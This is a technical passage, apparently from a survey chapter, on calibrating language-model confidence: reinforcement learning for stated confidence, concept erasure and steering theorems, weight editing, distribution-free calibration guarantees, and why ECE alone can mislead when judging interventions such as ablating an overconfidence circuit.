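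A developer can also train a model to report its uncertainty without choosing any direction or layer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, by Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), compares two ways of doing this with Llama-3.1-8B. One version gives a confidence score after its answer. The other writes a special marker during its reasoning whenever it seems uncertain. The researchers trained both versions with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

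For the confidence score p, the reward was

2p − p² if the answer is right, and −p² if it is wrong

If an answer has probability q of being right and the model reports confidence p, the expected reward is 2qp − p², which is highest when p = q. At q = 0.4, reporting 40% earns 0.16 on average and reporting 90% earns −0.09. The reward is the negative Brier score, plus 1 when the answer is right.

Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy went from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer a confidence of 35.8% would have produced a Brier score of 0.230, so the model also learned, to some extent, to assign higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

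The improvement was uneven across datasets. On TriviaQA, where the trained model was right 68.4% of the time, ECE fell only from 0.242 to 0.211. The model's average confidences on right and wrong answers imply an overall mean of about 48%, so it had gone from overconfident to underconfident. Most of the other datasets were harder, and part of the effect of training seems to have been to lower confidence on all questions.

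In a separate comparison, the trained model had an ECE of 0.036, against 0.185 for temperature scaling and 0.166 for a version that picks a temperature for each input. Guo and colleagues did not include Platt scaling, which can shift all the confidence scores down as well as stretch them. Platt scaling would have been a harder baseline to beat for a model that is badly overconfident on nearly everything.

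The marker had a different reward: 5 points for a right answer without it, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If the chance of being right is q, the average score is 3.5q with the marker and 7q − 2 without it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average score when q is below about 57%.

Averaged over six datasets, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may come from the rise in responses that ended with a proper answer line, from 58.9% to 99.9%. Before training, the marker appeared in about 46% of wrong responses and 3% of right ones. Afterward, it appeared in about 82% of wrong responses and 36% of right ones. The model had become much better at flagging its mistakes, but it also raised many false alarms. A marker is useful because it can appear early enough for a program to look up the missing fact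 before the model answers.

The two kinds of training changed the hidden states very differently. Guo and colleagues compared the original and trained models with centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when the distances between examples follow the same pattern in both sets of hidden states. The similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer at the confidence score, but fell steadily through the later layers at the marker. The weights had changed by similar amounts and in similar places in both trained models, so the difference doesn't come from one model having been trained harder.

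The outputs changed similarly. Training for the confidence score mostly altered the probabilities of the digits and left the reasoning before them almost untouched, while training for the marker also altered the tokens around it. Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence-score training sharpens a confidence signal the model already had, whereas marker training builds a new internal state. Using the logit lens at the confidence score, they also found that the original model ended up with high confidence for both right and wrong answers. After training, many wrong answers moved toward low confidence in the late layers.

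This fits the evidence that models often contain a better correctness signal than their stated confidence, but alignment close to 1 is weak proof of it. The measure depends mostly on the directions in which hidden states vary the most, so a change along one direction out of 4,096 could greatly alter the stated confidence and barely affect the measure. Running the same correctness probe before and after training would show more directly whether the signal had improved or the model had only learned to report it.

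## What can be proved about an edit to a hidden representation

Experiments show what an edit did to particular models on particular questions, while theorems about edits hold for any network that satisfies their assumptions. Nearly all of these theorems are about where hidden states lie, such as whether a probe can still detect a property in them or how far an edit has to move them. Calibration also depends on how often the model is right, so guaranteeing it requires a different kind of mathematics.

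### Erasing a property

Concept erasure changes hidden states so that nobody can predict a chosen property from them. A proof that an edit achieves this has to specify which kinds of predictor it covers. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) considers linear predictors, which include most probes. Hidden states linearly guard a property if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor b + w·h of the hidden state h has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. Convex losses include squared error and the loss used in logistic regression. If 60% of a model's answers are right and its hidden states linearly guard correctness, no logistic-regression probe can have a lower average loss than a constant forecast of 0.6.

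Belrose and colleagues proved that hidden states linearly guard a property exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every class. One half of the proof is short. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss at their average. A linear probe's average output on the right answers equals its output at their average hidden state, so

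average loss on right answers ≥ loss from predicting b + w·μ_right for all of them

The same is true of the wrong answers. If both averages equal μ, the probe does no better than the constant prediction b + w·μ. If the averages differ, a logistic-regression probe can always lower its loss slightly by giving some weight to the difference, which proves the other half.

Setting every hidden state to zero would make the averages equal, but it would also destroy everything else. LEACE is the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that equalizes the averages while moving the states as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

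h' = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that vary with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two classes, and states that vary in every direction, this reduces to

h' = h − d × w·(h − μ) / (w·d), where w = Σ⁻¹d

Here d is the difference between the class averages, and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states across all classes. The vector w points in the same direction as the best linear probe when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. LEACE therefore measures the property along the probe's direction but subtracts it along the mean difference. The steering experiments compared these two directions.

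Belrose and colleagues give an example with four equally likely states:

| Hidden state | Property | Second number deleted | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | no | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | yes | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | no | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The "yes" states average (0, 1) and the "no" states average (0, −1), so the averages differ only in the second number. Setting that number to 0 in every state makes the averages equal and moves the states by a mean squared distance of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. But the second number equals the first number plus 1 for "yes" or minus 1 for "no", so only the plus or minus 1 depends on the property. LEACE removes only that part, which moves every state by a distance of 1, so the mean squared distance is 1.

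Small edits matter when researchers use erasure to test whether a network relies on a property. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier method, which also satisfies the theorem but moves the hidden states further, raised the loss to 3.24. Researchers using only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

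A nonlinear function can sometimes recover a property that is linearly guarded. Suppose half the right answers lie at −2 along some direction and half at 2, while the wrong answers all lie at 0. Both groups average 0, but a nonlinear probe or a later layer of the network can separate them by their distance from 0. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a property so that no nonlinear function can recover it will damage other information, unless the person erasing it knows in detail how the data arose.

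*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal averages don't even guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if a linear probe gives four right answers scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3 and gives every wrong answer 0, both groups average 0, but a right answer outscores a wrong one 75% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the drop to about 0.5 that Cho and colleagues found experimentally after erasing the correctness direction.

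The same paper distinguishes guarding a property across a whole dataset from guarding it within each group. For example, right answers might lie further along a direction than wrong ones in mathematics but less far along it in history. Right and wrong answers could then have the same overall average, so LEACE would change nothing, but a probe trained on either subject alone would still tell them apart. This is a realistic concern for correctness because its direction differs so much between datasets.

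### Steering with the smallest change

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, used the same condition, equal averages, to study steering. They looked for the affine edit that gives one group of hidden states the average of another group while moving them as little as possible and leaving the second group alone. The best edit turns out to be the familiar one:

h' = h + (μ_target − μ_source), for states in the source group only

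By Jensen's inequality, the mean squared distance that the states move is at least the squared distance between the two averages. Adding the difference between the averages to every state achieves this minimum. The theorem requires only that the averages and variances are finite.

Adding a vector moves a group without changing its spread. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second edit, which matches the covariance as well. In one dimension it is

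h' = μ_target + (σ_target / σ_source)(h − μ_source)

Suppose confident states average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and hedged states average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Adding the mean difference moves a confident state at 14 to 6, which is four hedged standard deviations above the hedged average. The second edit, which also matches the standard deviation, moves it to 3, one standard deviation above that average. If both groups follow normal distributions, the second edit turns the confident distribution into the hedged one with the least possible movement. In many dimensions, the proof also requires that each group varies in every direction.

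Both edits apply only to the source group, so using them requires knowing which group each new state belongs to. When the groups are right and wrong answers, a probe has to predict the group, and if it makes mistakes, the theorem no longer holds exactly. Adding the vector to every state avoids having to classify them but achieves much less, because the gap between the two groups' averages stays the same.

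If an edit makes the average hidden state the same for wrong answers as for right ones, any linear readout will also have the same average score for both. Unless the edit also corrects the wrong answers, it makes mistakes harder to detect.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, derived an edit that applies one map to every state, so it needs no decision at run time. They began with two common recipes. In the first, researchers delete a concept by subtracting a state's component along a unit vector s:

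h' = h − (h·s)s

When s is the normalized mean difference, subtracting each hidden state's component along s is the same as LEACE if the states have an average of zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction. Real hidden states don't, which is one reason this recipe can disturb unrelated features. The other recipe subtracts twice as much, which reverses the sign of that component and so swaps a concept with its opposite.

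Swapping is a problem if the aim is to change in one direction only. MidSteer is the affine edit with the smallest mean squared change for which

Cov(h', source) = Cov(h, target)

After the edit, hidden states vary with the source concept as they previously varied with the target concept. Suppose the states are standardized, the source concept lies along (1, 0), and the target concept lies along (0, 1). The edit sends (x, y) to (0, x + y), so a source state (2, 0) becomes (0, 2), and a target state (0, 2) stays unchanged. A reflection would instead send that target state to (2, 0).

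Gaintseva and colleagues saw this difference when they edited an image generator to turn horses into motorcycles. All the methods made this change, but when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, the two reflection methods lowered the motorcycle score from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

The theorem requires the source concept to have some linear trace at the chosen layer, and it covers only one steering strength. Steering Llama-2-7B from toxicity toward helpfulness reduced its toxicity score the most, from 0.371 to 0.281, at five times that strength. The edit no longer satisfies the equation there, so this reduction supports the method but not the theorem.

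### When nonlinear erasure and steering are exact

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proved a guarantee against every possible reader, linear or not. They train one network, the encoder, to turn a hidden state into a new vector z, and another, the decoder, to rebuild the hidden state from z and the value of the property. The proof needs three conditions:

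- The hidden state is a function of the property and of everything else, these two are statistically independent, and no two combinations produce the same state.
- The decoder rebuilds every hidden state perfectly.
- z is statistically independent of the property.

Under these conditions, z contains no information about the property and retains all the hidden state's other information. Steering means giving the decoder a different value of the property while keeping z fixed.

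Exact steering needs one more condition, to rule out symmetries like that of a fair coin. Suppose that "everything else" is a fair coin toss. The encoder could set z to 1 for heads and 2 for tails when an answer lacks the property, and swap those values when it has the property. Both values of z are then equally likely with or without the property, so z doesn't reveal it, and a decoder that receives both z and the property can recover the toss. But changing the property while keeping z also flips the decoded toss. If the coin landed heads 70% of the time, this code would fail the independence condition, because z = 1 would have a probability of 70% without the property and 30% with it.

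Training may not reach any of these ideal conditions. In tests on short biographies, Simai and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance, while another classifier could still predict the person's profession 74% of the time. With the best earlier method, profession accuracy was 61% at the same gender accuracy. The advantage was smaller in text generation. Their method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, compared with 0.078 for the affine edit that matches averages and covariances, when the outputs were similarly relevant to the prompt.

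The independence condition is hard to accept for correctness, because the rest of the hidden state includes information about the question's topic and difficulty, and both help predict whether the answer is right. An edit that removed all information about correctness would have to remove some information about topic and difficulty too. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, small departures from independence caused only small losses, but the departure may be large for correctness, since difficulty can account for most of a probe's success.

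*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) presents another method for optimal nonlinear erasure, which uses a separate map for each class to send its states to a shared distribution. Choosing the right map for each state requires a perfect predictor of its class. When classes overlap, some states go through the wrong map, and Saillenfest shows that these errors prevent exact erasure. Judging by probe results, the states for right and wrong answers do overlap.

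### Setting a quantity to a chosen value

Most of these theorems treat a property as present or absent, but confidence is a matter of degree. LEACE extends to continuous properties, though its guarantee then covers only squared error. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, move such a property to a chosen value. They fit a linear readout, η = β₀ + β·z, to a compressed version of the vectors and make the smallest change that gives the target η\*:

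Δz = (η\* − η) β / ‖β‖²

Suppose β = (3, 4) and the readout is a log-odds of 2, which means a confidence of 88%. To lower the log-odds to 0, a confidence of 50%, the edit adds −2/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32) to the hidden representation. The dot product of this edit with β is exactly −2, the required change in log-odds.

The algebra guarantees the readout's new value, but only an experiment can show whether the edit changes the network's behavior. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on how strongly each of 22 verbs favors "gave her a book" over "gave a book to her". They edited this preference in steering vectors and added the vectors to Llama-2-13B. Reversing each verb's preference reversed its effect on the model's later choices. The same vectors encoded how surprising a verb's sentence structure was, but the model did not use that information in its later choices. An edit can therefore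 set a readout of confidence to the intended value without changing the model's behavior.

### Protecting what the model already does

Developers who edit weights usually want everything else to stay the same. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, guarantee this for a list of stored inputs. Like ROME, their method treats W as a matrix that turns keys into values. They collect the keys to protect in a matrix K₀ and multiply the proposed change Δ by a projection P that removes every direction those keys use. Then ΔPK₀ = 0, and

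(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

For example, let W be the identity matrix, and let the protected keys be (1, 0) and (3, 0). To make the new key (1, 1) retrieve (3, 1), the edit can depend only on a key's second number, so the new matrix has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Both protected keys still retrieve the same values. But the unprotected key (1, 0.5), which used to retrieve (1, 0.5), now retrieves (2, 0.5). The theorem doesn't limit the change for such keys, and the retrieved value would change more for a key with a larger component in an unprotected direction.

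In practice, edits also protect the listed keys only approximately. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. With that many keys, hardly any direction is completely unused, so the method treats a direction as unused if the keys' total squared size along it is at most 0.01.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of them succeeded, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, a standard method without the projection. Specificity, which measures whether neighboring facts stay the same, was 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT. But it had been 89.5% before any editing, so the edits still affected many facts they should have left alone. A calibration edit with this protection would preserve the model's confidence on stored inputs, even where that confidence was already wrong.

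### When an edit only rescales confidence

None of these theorems shows whether an edit can do more than post-hoc calibration. The following derivation, which doesn't come from any of the cited papers, answers that for the simplest case, a linear readout of confidence:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Let s stand for the score w·h + b. Adding a vector v with strength a to every hidden state changes the score to

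w·(h + a v) + b = s + a(w·v)

The added term doesn't depend on h, so it shifts every score by the same amount, just as changing the constant b would. If v is at right angles to w, the scores don't change.

Another simple edit shrinks each hidden state along w, multiplying its component in that direction by k:

h' = h − (1 − k)(w·h / ‖w‖²) w

This turns w·h into k(w·h). If b is zero, it multiplies every score by k, which is temperature scaling with T = 1/k. Shrinking the states and then adding the vector gives

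s' = k s + (1 − k)b + a(w·v)

The new score is k times the old one, plus a constant, so the two edits together amount to Platt scaling, which can't reorder the answers when k is positive.

For the ten invented answers used earlier to explain calibration, Platt scaling gave a slope of 0.67 and a constant of −0.95. If their scores come from a linear readout with b = 0, multiplying the hidden states by k = 0.67 and adding a vector for which a(w·v) = −0.95 produces the same correction.

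An edit can reorder the answers only if it depends on more of the hidden state than its score. A general affine edit, h' = Ah + c, changes the readout to (Aᵀw)·h plus a constant, which is a new linear probe on the original states. If a second probe sets the strength of the edit, the edit adds that probe's information to the score. Either edit can improve AUROC, but a program outside the network could compute the same scores from the original hidden states. The method of Zhou and colleagues can't reorder the answers if each target is an increasing function of the old score.

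Most steering happens before the last layer, and later layers are nonlinear, so adding the same vector can change the scores of different answers by different amounts. Normalization before the output layer is also nonlinear, and entropy neurons depend on it. Suppose the later layers compute the score h₁ + 2 max(0, h₂). An answer with (h₁, h₂) = (1, −3) scores 1, and an answer with (0.5, −0.5) scores 0.5. Adding (0, 1) to both leaves the first score at 1 but raises the second to 1.5, which reverses their order. Researchers have to measure whether the new order is better, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it is.

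### Why calibration needs outcomes

A theorem that involves only hidden states can't guarantee calibration, because calibration also depends on which answers are correct. For example, a model could name the prime minister of each country with an average confidence of 80% and be right 80% of the time. After a year of elections, it might be right only 60% of the time. Its weights, hidden states and confidence on these questions haven't changed, so every theorem about those hidden states still holds, but the model is no longer calibrated.

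Erasure and steering can use labels such as "right" and "wrong", but their theorems constrain the averages of hidden states, not how often answers at 80% confidence are right. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, point out that a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. Such a forecast needs no information from the hidden states, so forecasts can be calibrated even after complete erasure, though estimating the frequency still requires graded answers.

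Held-out answers with known outcomes can provide a real guarantee. Suppose a developer fixes the edit and one confidence bin, such as 75% to 85%, then collects n independent answers in that bin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed accuracy is likely to be from the true accuracy:

P(|observed − true| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 1,000 answers, this is 0.043. If 790 of them are right, the true accuracy is between about 75% and 83%, with at least 95% confidence. The table also shows the margin that holds for ten bins at once, each with the stated number of answers. This margin is wider because any of the ten estimates could be off.

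| Answers in each bin | Margin for one bin | Margin for ten bins at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.173 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

The inequality holds for any model and any kind of question, but the answers have to be independent, so ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten cases. Future answers also have to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

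### Calibration without assumptions about the data

Guarantees of this kind are called distribution-free because they require no particular pattern in the data. Gupta and colleagues proved that Platt scaling and temperature scaling can't have a distribution-free guarantee, even with unlimited held-out data. These methods can give every answer a slightly different confidence, such as 0.7312 or 0.7313. The held-out set may contain only one answer with a given confidence, or none, and one outcome can't establish how often answers with that confidence are right. Answers with nearby confidences would help only if accuracy changed smoothly between them, which is an assumption about the data. Since vector addition and shrinking amount to Platt scaling for a linear readout, they can't have such a guarantee either.

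Binning avoids the problem because many answers share one value. Histogram binning sorts the held-out answers by score, divides them into bins of equal size, and replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin. A developer could apply it to an edited model's confidence, but the guarantee would come from the binning and would also hold without the edit.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, distinguish marginal calibration, which allows a set fraction of cases to be exceptions, from the stronger conditional calibration, which requires every confidence value to be close to the true frequency of positives. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.2 to 90% of cases, of which 30% turn out positive, and 0.8 to the rest, of which 60% do. Its confidence is within 0.1 of the true frequency for 90% of cases, so it is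 marginally calibrated at that tolerance if 10% of cases may be exceptions. It is conditionally calibrated only at a tolerance of 0.2. A user who acts only on high confidence needs the conditional guarantee, because all of that user's cases could be exceptions under the marginal one.

An earlier proof required splitting the held-out data into one part for setting the bin boundaries and another for measuring accuracy. Gupta and Ramdas calculated that this proof requires about 17,500 cases to guarantee marginal calibration within 0.1, with ten bins and a 10% chance of failure. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,650 cases for the same tolerance and chance of failure if the ten bins are fixed in advance and each contains 265 cases.

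They then proved that splitting the data is unnecessary. Once the boundaries are known, the cases inside a bin behave like independent draws from that part of the distribution, even though the boundaries came from the same data. In a test on credit defaults with 1,000 held-out cases, the confidence was within 0.05 of the observed frequency for about 79% of test cases without splitting and 63% with it.

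Many applications can do without full calibration as long as the error rate is known to be acceptable among the answers a system gives without human help. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a system for multiple-choice questions. The system corrects the model's stated confidence using held-out data, answers when the corrected confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person. A certificate, also computed from held-out data, gives an upper bound on the error rate among the questions the system answers.

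*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) shows how to choose a threshold without invalidating the guarantee. The researchers fix a list of G candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. For each candidate, they use the binomial distribution to compute an exact upper limit on the error rate at a confidence level of 1 − δ/G, where δ is the overall chance of failure they will accept. Dividing δ by G corrects for testing several candidates. They then use the lowest threshold whose limit is within their target error rate.

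With ten candidates and δ = 5%, each limit must hold with 99.5% confidence. If 500 answers pass a threshold and none of them is wrong, the exact limit is 1 − 0.005^(1/500), or about 1.1%. Hoeffding's inequality would give 7.3%, so the exact calculation is much more useful when errors are rare. If no candidate meets the target for some class of decisions, the system escalates all of them.

These guarantees can fail when the questions change. *CALIBER* (2026) describes models trained to report calibrated confidence on mathematics problems, then tested on general science and trivia. They were better calibrated than models trained with other methods, but their confidence still deviated from their accuracy on the new questions. Gupta and colleagues extended their results to covariate shift, in which the mix of questions changes but the chance of being right on each question stays the same. This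 covers a test set with too many easy questions, but not the elections, because they change which answers are right. Detecting that drop in accuracy would require newly graded answers.

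## How to tell whether an edit improved calibration

Many of the studies described so far judge an edit mainly by whether it lowers ECE, but an edit can lower ECE while making confidence less informative. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) used a vision transformer that labels ImageNet pictures with 85.1% accuracy. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 labeled pictures and used that single number as its confidence for each of 40,000 others.

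| Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| The same number for every picture | 0.002 | 0.275 |

The constant had by far the lowest ECE, and it left accuracy unchanged because the predicted labels stayed the same. Only the multiclass Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all 1,000 classes, and a similar logarithmic measure showed that something had gone wrong. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and calibration error, or focus mainly on them.

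### The three parts of the Brier score

Since the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, one has to split it into parts to find out which of them an edit changed. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose every answer in a bin has confidence p, and a share q of them are right. Their average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

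The first term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the error that would remain if the gap were zero. Averaging over all the bins, where w_k is the share of answers in bin k and a is the overall accuracy, gives

Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k (q_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The three terms of the Brier score are calibration error, resolution and outcome variance. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence bins, so higher is better. Outcome variance depends only on how often the model is right. It equals the score of a constant forecast set to the model's accuracy, because the other two terms are then zero.

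For the ten invented answers used earlier, the parts are as follows, up to rounding.

| Confidence assigned | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.97, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.197 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Platt scaling removes the calibration error but leaves the resolution unchanged, because the same answers still share a bin. The constant forecast removes both the calibration error and the resolution. An edit must raise resolution to do something that remapping the scores could not.

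*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) splits the Brier score for three kinds of confidence in Qwen2.5 models. The models answered 28% of the 842 questions correctly.

| Confidence signal | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
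| Probe on hidden states | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

ECE ranks the three signals in the reverse order of the Brier score. Verbalized confidence had the lowest ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy. In nine of the ten model-dataset combinations, it never exceeded 50% after recalibration.

The split is exact only if all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, and it depends on the choice of bins. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) avoids fixed bins by fitting an isotonic regression to the test answers and counting the resulting drop in the Brier score as miscalibration. The discrimination term is the amount by which the remapped scores then improve on a constant forecast. This method can make the scores look better than they are when there are few answers,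 because the regression is fitted and scored on the same ones.

AUROC is a simpler check. Kumaran and colleagues found that verbalized confidence had a higher ECE than recalibrated token probabilities (0.16–0.27 versus 0.03–0.11) and a lower AUROC (0.53–0.60 versus 0.63–0.75). They regard the AUROC difference as the real one because recalibration can't remove it.

### Turning down the overconfidence circuit

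Zhao and colleagues traced inflated confidence ratings to a small circuit, then intervened on its ten highest-ranked components in two ways. Mean ablation replaces each component's output with its average over prompts in which the researchers had swapped the model's wrong answer for the correct one. Steering subtracts α times the average difference between the component's outputs on the original and swapped prompts. Both interventions apply only while the model rates its answer, so they can't change the answer.

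The best settings lowered ECE by 78% to 97% on PopQA, 81% to 83% on NQ-Open, and 33% to 57% on MMLU. The table shows some of the PopQA results. The last column, a(1 − a), is the Brier score of a constant forecast and does not come from the paper.

| Model and intervention | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 0.570 | 0.495 | about 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 | about 0.16 |
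| Llama-3.2-3B, steering, α = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | about 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, steering, α = 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | about 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, none | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mean ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, steering, α = 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.141 |

Qwen answered 17.0% of the questions correctly, so its outcome variance is 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141. The column uses an estimated accuracy of 20% for Llama. If nearly all of Llama's original ratings were similar, its Brier score would be roughly its outcome variance plus its squared ECE. The variance would then be about 0.495 − 0.570² = 0.17, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 22%.

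Mean ablation in Llama produced the largest drop in ECE in the study, but if accuracy was 20%, the ratings were no better than a constant. If accuracy was 22%, a constant would have a Brier score of 0.172 and the ratings would be slightly informative. Comparing mean ablation with steering doesn't depend on this estimate, because all the Llama rows concern the same answers and so have the same outcome variance. Steering at α = 0.5 had more than three times the ECE of mean ablation but a clearly lower Brier score, which points to higher resolution. Mean ablation gives each component the same output for every question, so it may also have erased differences between the ratings.

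(Some discrimination could survive without affecting the Brier score much. If the ablated ratings all lay between 18% and 22%, they could still rank the answers well, and Platt scaling could spread them out again. AUROC would show this, but Zhao and colleagues measured only ECE and the Brier score.)

Steering Qwen left an ECE of 0.111, six times as high as mean ablation left in Llama, but its Brier score of 0.130 beat the constant forecast's 0.141. The average squared gap between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the square of the average gap, so the calibration term of the Brier score was at least 0.111² = 0.012. The resolution was therefore at least about 0.141 + 0.012 − 0.130 = 0.023, a sixth of the outcome variance. Qwen's steered ratings were probably more useful for deciding which answers to trust, even though the Llama intervention did better by ECE.

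The results on MMLU look weak by either measure. Stating 50% for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the accuracy. Qwen's best steered ratings scored 0.263, which is worse, and Llama's scored 0.242, which is only slightly better. Mean ablation in Llama lowered ECE from 0.171 to 0.166 but raised the Brier score from 0.265 to 0.269.

Zhao and colleagues also steered the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. On PopQA, its ECE was 0.647 before steering and 0.068 afterward. On NQ-Open, it dropped to 0.109, having started at 0.626. They give no Brier scores for this model, so it is unclear whether its ratings became more accurate, as the smaller Qwen's did, or merely lower.

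### Compared with remapping the scores

Zhao and colleagues compared the interventions with post-hoc calibration of the same ratings in four of their six combinations of model and dataset. The table shows ECE.

| Method | Llama, PopQA | Qwen, NQ-Open | Llama, MMLU | Llama, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.555 | 0.176 | 0.507 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.245 |
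| Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 0.057 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.245 |
| Best steering | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.088 |

Platt scaling had a lower ECE than the best steering in all four cases, and it needs no access to the network. Temperature scaling, which can't shift all the ratings down, did badly except on MMLU.

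The researchers fitted the calibrators on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. For steering, they tried a range of strengths on the full dataset and reported the best result, so they used the same labels to choose the strength and to score it. This probably makes steering look only slightly better than it is, because there were thousands of questions and only one number to choose. But steering, as tested, also needed labeled answers, so it isn't an option for people who have none.

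Zhao and colleagues reply that they weren't trying to beat existing calibrators. They present steering as a complement that changes the model's computation instead of its output, and they regard the drop in ECE as further causal evidence for the circuit. Changing ten components did move the ratings a long way on the full dataset, including on questions unlike those used to find the circuit, so the drop is good evidence that these components raise stated confidence. It is much weaker evidence that changing them makes confidence more trustworthy, because the models were so overconfident that almost anything that lowered their ratings would have reduced ECE.

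Platt scaling's ECE of 0.008 has the same weakness. If Llama's ratings contained little information about which answers were right, the best-fitting curve would be nearly flat and turn every rating into roughly the average accuracy. Subramani saw this in models that call software tools. Two post-hoc methods gave all calls such similar confidences that a user following them would have rejected every call when errors were moderately or very harmful. The comparison with Platt scaling would need Brier scores or AUROC for both methods to show which gives more useful ratings.

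### Smooth ECE

Ordinary ECE can also change a lot when the bin edges move. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.69 and gets 40 right, then gives another 100 with a confidence of 0.71 and gets all of them right. With a bin edge at 0.70, each group has a gap of 0.29 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.29. With one bin from 0.65 to 0.75, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero.

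Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran introduced smooth ECE in 2023 to avoid this problem. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, it takes the difference between outcome and confidence, y − p, for each answer and blends it with those of answers at nearby confidences:

smooth ECE = ∫ |(1/n) Σ K(t, p_i)(y_i − p_i)| dt

K is a bell-shaped curve centered on the answer's confidence and reflected at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside that range. The method finds the width that equals the resulting smooth ECE, which is about 0.05 in the example. A small value makes sense because moving each confidence by 0.01, to 0.70, would make the model perfectly calibrated.

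Smooth ECE makes studies easier to compare and prevents researchers from choosing bins after seeing the results. The constant forecast still scores well, with a smooth ECE of 0.002 in Chidambaram and Ge's test.

### A measure based on decisions

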